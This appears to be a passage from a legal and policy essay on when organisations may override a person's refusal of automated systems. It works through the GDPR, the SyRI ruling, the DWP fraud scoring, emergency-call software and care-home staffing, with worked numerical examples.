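Human staff are limited, and an organisation will eventually tell someone who refuses a machine that another concern matters more. A benefits office may cite fraud, and a care home may cite its other residents. Someone then has to decide whether that concern justifies overriding the refusal or is just an excuse.

### What each wording requires

Under the 2020 study, an organisation could turn down a request for a human on "competing legitimate overriding grounds". Canada complained about the number of qualifiers. It guessed that the drafters wanted to leave states room for exceptions on policy grounds, and asked them to say so more concretely.

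The 2021 draft in the Council of Europe record made the problem worse by adding "the nature of the service" as a second reason. Unlike an overriding ground, the nature of a service does not have to outweigh anything, and the company that designs the service largely decides its nature. A bank that has closed its branches and phone lines could claim that its service is by nature an app. The phrase makes sense only for the few services whose purpose is to provide a machine, such as a chess program.

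Neither text says who has to prove that a ground exists. Other European rules are clearer.

| Rule | What defeats the refusal | Who must prove it |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 study, human contact | "Competing legitimate overriding grounds" | Not stated |
| 2021 draft, human contact | The same grounds, or the nature of the service | Not stated |
| GDPR, Article 21 | Compelling legitimate grounds that override the person's interests, or a need for the data in legal claims | The organisation, once she has given reasons relating to her situation |
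| Convention 108+ | Legitimate grounds that override her interests or rights | The organisation |
| European Convention on Human Rights, Article 8 | A legal basis, a legitimate aim, and a measure that is necessary and proportionate | The state, once she has shown an interference |

The GDPR sets the highest standard of the five, and it lets no ground override an objection to direct marketing. In their 2018 guidance, European regulators contrasted profiling that benefits society, such as predicting the spread of a contagious disease, with profiling that serves only a company's business interests.

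The state's burden under Article 8 is lighter than it looks. In *McDonald*, where a London council withdrew a night carer, the European Court of Human Rights said it would replace the national courts' assessment only for compelling reasons, and that the applicant had given none. A person who brings a case before that court may therefore need a compelling reason herself if her own country's courts have already weighed the case properly, whereas the GDPR puts that burden on the organisation that wants to override her refusal.

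### How the Dutch state lost the SyRI case

The burden of proof was decisive in the SyRI case. Dutch authorities could combine up to 17 categories of records in SyRI, a system that gave points for signs of possible fraud, such as two people claiming from different addresses while apparently living together. If the points passed a threshold and an analyst judged the case worth investigating, the person could stay in a register of risk reports for two years without knowing it.

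The Hague District Court (2020) accepted that fighting fraud was a pressing need. The state put social security fraud at €153 million and welfare fraud at between €500 million and €1 billion, and the claimants, mainly civil society groups, did not dispute this. They argued that stricter checks on new applications would solve the problem, but the court said they had not provided enough facts to show this. The court also did not require the state to prove in advance that SyRI worked.

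The state lost because it could not show that it had struck a fair balance. It had kept the risk model secret to stop people adapting their behaviour to it, so the court could not check how the model worked. The judges also could not rule out bias against poor people or immigrants, a concern because the authorities had used SyRI only in "problem districts". Nobody had to tell people that SyRI had processed their data. Each participating body decided for itself whether its records were necessary, and no independent body reviewed a whole project beforehand.

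The Hague judges did not object to risk profiles as such. They distinguished SyRI from earlier Dutch cases in which authorities had compared a limited set of data using profiles based on objective criteria.

The court left the claimants to prove that a less intrusive method would work, while the state had to show that its safeguards were adequate. The claimants' burden seems unfair, because the authorities, not the claimants, had the figures on fraud in new applications.

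State Secretary Tamara van Ark told the lower house of the Dutch parliament in April 2020 that the government would not appeal, partly because SyRI had not proved effective (Tweede Kamer, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid*, 2020). The government said in a written answer (Tweede Kamer, 2020) that it could find no investigation that had resulted from SyRI's reports in one of the towns where it had run. Van Ark still planned a new tool with better safeguards, and other risk-based checks continued.

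The ruling made other authorities more careful. Digital Freedom Fund's *The SyRI Victory*, an account by an organisation that funds such lawsuits, reports that the Dutch employment agency began reviewing its fraud systems and that many municipal councils questioned their own. The ruling did not end data sharing. The claimants' coalition, SyRI-coalitie, cited it in *Behandeling wetsvoorstel Wet Gegevensverwerking Samenwerkingsverbanden* (2020), a letter to the cabinet about a bill on data sharing between public bodies and their partners. The resulting law took effect on 1 March 2025, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Entry into effect of the Data Processing by Partnerships Act* (2024). It covers four existing partnerships, whose work includes fighting organised crime and money laundering.

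### Five questions

A judge or complaints officer could combine these rules into five questions:

1. Before the person refused, did a law or published policy already allow the organisation to turn down this kind of refusal?
2. Whose interests would suffer if the organisation accepted it?
3. How much would they suffer, counting the similar refusals that the organisation can realistically expect?
4. Could the organisation prevent that harm in a way that intrudes less on the person?
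5. Does the harm that remains outweigh what she would lose?

The organisation should have to prove its answers to the first four questions, because it has the records. On the fifth, she can explain what is at stake for her, but she should not lose just because she says little.

There also has to be a lower limit on how people are treated when other grounds override a refusal. According to the Council of Europe study, states must safeguard human dignity even when they restrict a right in order to balance it against other interests. A care home that is short of staff may therefore keep a resident waiting for a nurse, but it may not leave her dirty for days or let a robot wash her by force.

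### Screening benefit claims for fraud

A benefits office that scores claims is protecting public money, which is clearly a legitimate ground. UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026) gives the British government's estimate of benefit fraud as 2.2 per cent, down from a peak of 3.0 per cent. But the third question is how much fraud would go undetected without the score, which can be much less than the total.

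Universal Credit claimants in the UK can request an advance on their first payment and repay it later. Since 2021 the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has used machine learning to flag suspicious requests, and employees decide whether to reject them. *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) reports that employees rejected about 7,000 flagged requests over three years, saving less than £5 million. Auditors had earlier estimated that suspected fraud on advances came to between £98 million and £147 million in 18 months. Fraud has since fallen sharply, but mostly because of the department's other controls.

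The model also referred foreign nationals more often than British ones. It referred people aged 35 and over more often than its accuracy for that group justified. The DWP has promised to retrain the model, but did not tell Trendall whether the savings exceed what the tool has cost. Given these figures, someone who refused to be scored would have a good argument that her refusal does very little harm.

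The less intrusive alternative is for an employee to check the claim without seeing a score. The DWP has reviewed 1.15 million Universal Credit claims since August 2022, according to Beyond the Vote's digest of a parliamentary report (2026), and the government plans to add up to 3,000 counter-fraud staff. The DWP could therefore hardly argue that it has nobody to check a few thousand more. This may soon matter to many more people, because the department is testing an AI model to choose which Universal Credit claims its staff review, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026).

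Suppose an office receives 100,000 claims, 1,000 of them fraudulent, and its score catches 70 per cent of the fraud. The office then lets claimants refuse scoring, and 2 per cent of honest claimants and 40 per cent of fraudulent ones refuse.

| Claims | Total | Fraudulent | Caught by the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims, if nobody refuses | 100,000 | 1,000 | 700 |
| Claims still scored after refusals | 97,620 | 600 | 420 |
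| Claims whose owners refuse | 2,380 | 400 | 0 |

Scoring now catches 420 fraudulent claims instead of 700. But if staff review all 2,380 unscored claims and also catch 70 per cent of the fraud in them, they will find the other 280. At an hour per claim, this would take one employee about a year and a half. The office should therefore accept refusals of scoring, but nobody should be able to refuse a check altogether. A court applying current law might be less generous to people who refuse scoring, because, judging by the SyRI ruling, an office with a clear statute, an explained model and independent oversight would probably win.

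### Holding a refusal against someone

Of the 2,380 people who refuse, 16.8 per cent are committing fraud, compared with 0.6 per cent of those who accept the score. Refusing has become a warning sign, and an office that ignores it ignores accurate information. But about five in six people who refuse are honest.

When a claimant refuses automated assessment, the office can send her claim to an employee, since that is what she asked for. But it should not treat her refusal as evidence of fraud, stop her payments during the review or use the refusal in later scores. Otherwise an honest person who needs the money would be afraid to refuse, and so could not "decide freely", as the 2020 study put it.

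Penalizing refusal would also make it a less useful warning sign of fraud. Once fraudsters learned that refusing attracted suspicion, many would agree to be scored and hope to pass. The people who still refused would increasingly be those who strongly object to being scored.

How strongly a refusal suggests fraud depends on how many honest people refuse. If 20 per cent of them did, only 2 per cent of the claims from people who refused would be fraudulent, but staff would have 20,200 to review. The office could then reasonably say that it can't check them all, and perhaps review a random sample.

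### What happens to everyone else's score

Refusals can also affect people who accept scoring. Suppose the score wrongly flags 5 per cent of honest claims. If nobody refuses, it flags 5,650 claims, of which 12.4 per cent are fraudulent. After the refusals, it flags 5,271, of which 8.0 per cent are fraudulent. An honest claimant is no more likely to be flagged than before, but staff spend a larger share of their time on honest people.

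Retraining could make matters worse. The office would have 600 fraudulent claims to train the model on instead of 1,000, which would make estimates based on them about 29 per cent less precise. Those claims would also come from fraudsters who did not bother to refuse, so the model might get worse at spotting the careful ones. If one nationality refused more often than others, the model could become less accurate for that group.

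Refusals may make the model less accurate, which is a legitimate concern about other people's rights. But the office should have to measure this effect, not just give a general warning about it. It could compare the model's errors before and after refusals, and ask people who refused whether it may use the results of their human reviews to test the model.

### Emergency calls

Someone calling an ambulance can't spend a minute discussing software. The competing grounds are the patient's life and the lives of callers further back in the queue, which are the strongest grounds in the four cases. The GDPR reflects this, because the right to object under Article 21 does not apply if the ambulance service's legal ground is the need to protect someone's life.

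The software's benefit is less certain. In a Danish trial published in 2021, Stig Nikolaj Blomberg and colleagues tested a system that listened to calls for signs of cardiac arrest. Dispatchers recognised 93.1 per cent of cases with its alerts and 90.5 per cent without them. The difference could have been due to chance, though newer systems may do better.

Software that listens while a human talks to the caller is less intrusive than software that talks to the caller itself. An ambulance service should be able to override a caller's refusal of listening software during the call, because even a small chance of saving a life outweighs such a limited intrusion. After the emergency, the caller should be able to refuse the use of her recording to train the system.

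A request to speak to a human should nearly always succeed. The exception is when every emergency line is busy, for example after a train crash. A machine that questions the waiting callers may identify one who is with someone who has stopped breathing. A caller who won't talk to the machine should keep her place in the queue, but she can't expect to move ahead of a caller with an emergency like that.

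### A care home short of staff

In *McDonald*, the council expected to save about £22,000 a year by withdrawing the night carer. The European Court of Human Rights accepted the country's economic well-being and the interests of other people in care as legitimate aims. It also noted how carefully the council had reviewed the woman's needs and tried to reach an agreement with her and her partner. But it awarded her €1,000 for the period when the council had not followed its own assessment. A home that wants to rely on a staff shortage should therefore follow its own care plans and keep a record of what it tried.

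A care home should first ask which residents are happy to have a robot wash them. Suppose 30 residents need washing, each wash takes 20 minutes, and two carers have three hours each in the morning. They can wash 18 people. If 12 residents choose the robot, everyone who wants a carer gets one. If only eight do, four people have to wait until the afternoon, and the home can rotate who waits.

On a day when half the staff are ill, the needs of other residents would probably override a request for a carer. A permanent shortage is different, because the home chose how many people to employ. If it cannot provide the carers it promised, it should hire more or stop admitting residents. A public authority with a fixed budget would have a stronger defence, as *McDonald* shows.

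Carers have rights too. In 2003 the English High Court heard the case of two disabled sisters whose parents wanted carers to lift them by hand instead of always using a hoist. The judge weighed the sisters' dignity against the carers' safety and thought a blanket ban on lifting by hand would probably be unlawful. A care home should likewise assess each resident individually, since a carer can safely lift some people but not others.

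### When cost counts

A shop that says humans are too expensive has the weakest case of the four, because it relies on its own financial interest. Article 8 lists the economic well-being of the country as a legitimate aim, but not a company's profits. The shop could still try to rely on the rights of others, such as its owner's property rights. Under the GDPR, a wish to save money would rarely be compelling.

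Cost should count against a refusal when the money would otherwise meet someone else's comparable need, as in a public care budget, or when paying for humans would force a useful service to close. The organisation should have to give figures. For example, if a small online shop gets 200 enquiries a month, 8 per cent of customers ask for a human and each conversation lasts ten minutes, an employee needs less than three hours a month. The shop can offer a callback the next day, which costs much less than keeping someone by the phone.

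Today the shop would probably still win, because most customers outside Spain and California have no general right to a human for the shop to override. Under the 2020 wording, the shop should lose if the customer wants a refund or has paid twice. It would have a better case if she only wanted advice on choosing a lamp, since she could ask another shop.

### Fees and slower service

Organisations may prefer to charge people who refuse, or to make them wait. Under the GDPR, people can exercise rights such as the right to object for free, unless the request is clearly unfounded or excessive. An office therefore could not charge a claimant for objecting to her score, although the Court of Justice has left open the possibility of a social network charging for an ad-free version.

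Consumer law offers a model for pricing human contact. Traders in the EU may not charge customers more than the basic rate to phone about an existing contract, and the Court of Justice held in 2017 that this means no more than the price of an ordinary call. A similar rule could forbid fees for human help with a problem with an existing purchase or with any public service. For optional advice, a fee that covers the cost seems acceptable. In the earlier staffing example, each conversation with an agent cost the company about $6, so a $25 charge would mainly discourage people from asking.

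Slower service is easier to justify, because people take longer than software. A week's wait for a human decision on a boiler loan is tolerable if the borrower knows about it beforehand. The limit should depend on how much the delay harms the applicant. A Universal Credit advance helps people through the roughly five weeks before their first payment, so a six-week review would be as bad as a rejection. The benefits office should deal with such claims first or pay while it checks. A regulator can also compare the wait with the work involved. If a review takes an hour and the queue is three days long, the office should have to explain why people who refuse scoring wait a month.

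### What to write when turning down a refusal

An organisation that overrides a refusal should give its reasons in writing, before it uses the machine if possible. A care home's notice could be short:

> You asked for a carer to wash you every morning. Three of our five carers are ill today, and we tried two agencies without success. Our published staffing policy lets us delay washes in this situation. You can have a carer give you a full wash at three o'clock or a short one at noon, or you can use the machine now. Your usual arrangement starts again tomorrow. The duty manager, Ms Patel, made this decision. You can ask the director to review it today or complain to the inspectorate, and neither will affect your care.

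If the notice said only "for operational reasons", the resident would have nothing specific to challenge. If the problem continues, the home should have to make a new decision each time, or at least set a date for reviewing the old one, so that an emergency arrangement does not become the normal rota by default.

Notices about fraud are more difficult because detailed reasons could help people cheat. The DWP gave this reason for withholding information from 17 fields of its public record on the advances model. A researcher at the Public Law Project, a legal charity, told Trendall that people can challenge such omissions when they make a freedom of information request, but have no similar way to challenge them in these records. A fraud notice should therefore say what kind of information the office has withheld and why, and name an independent body that can see all of it and overturn the decision.
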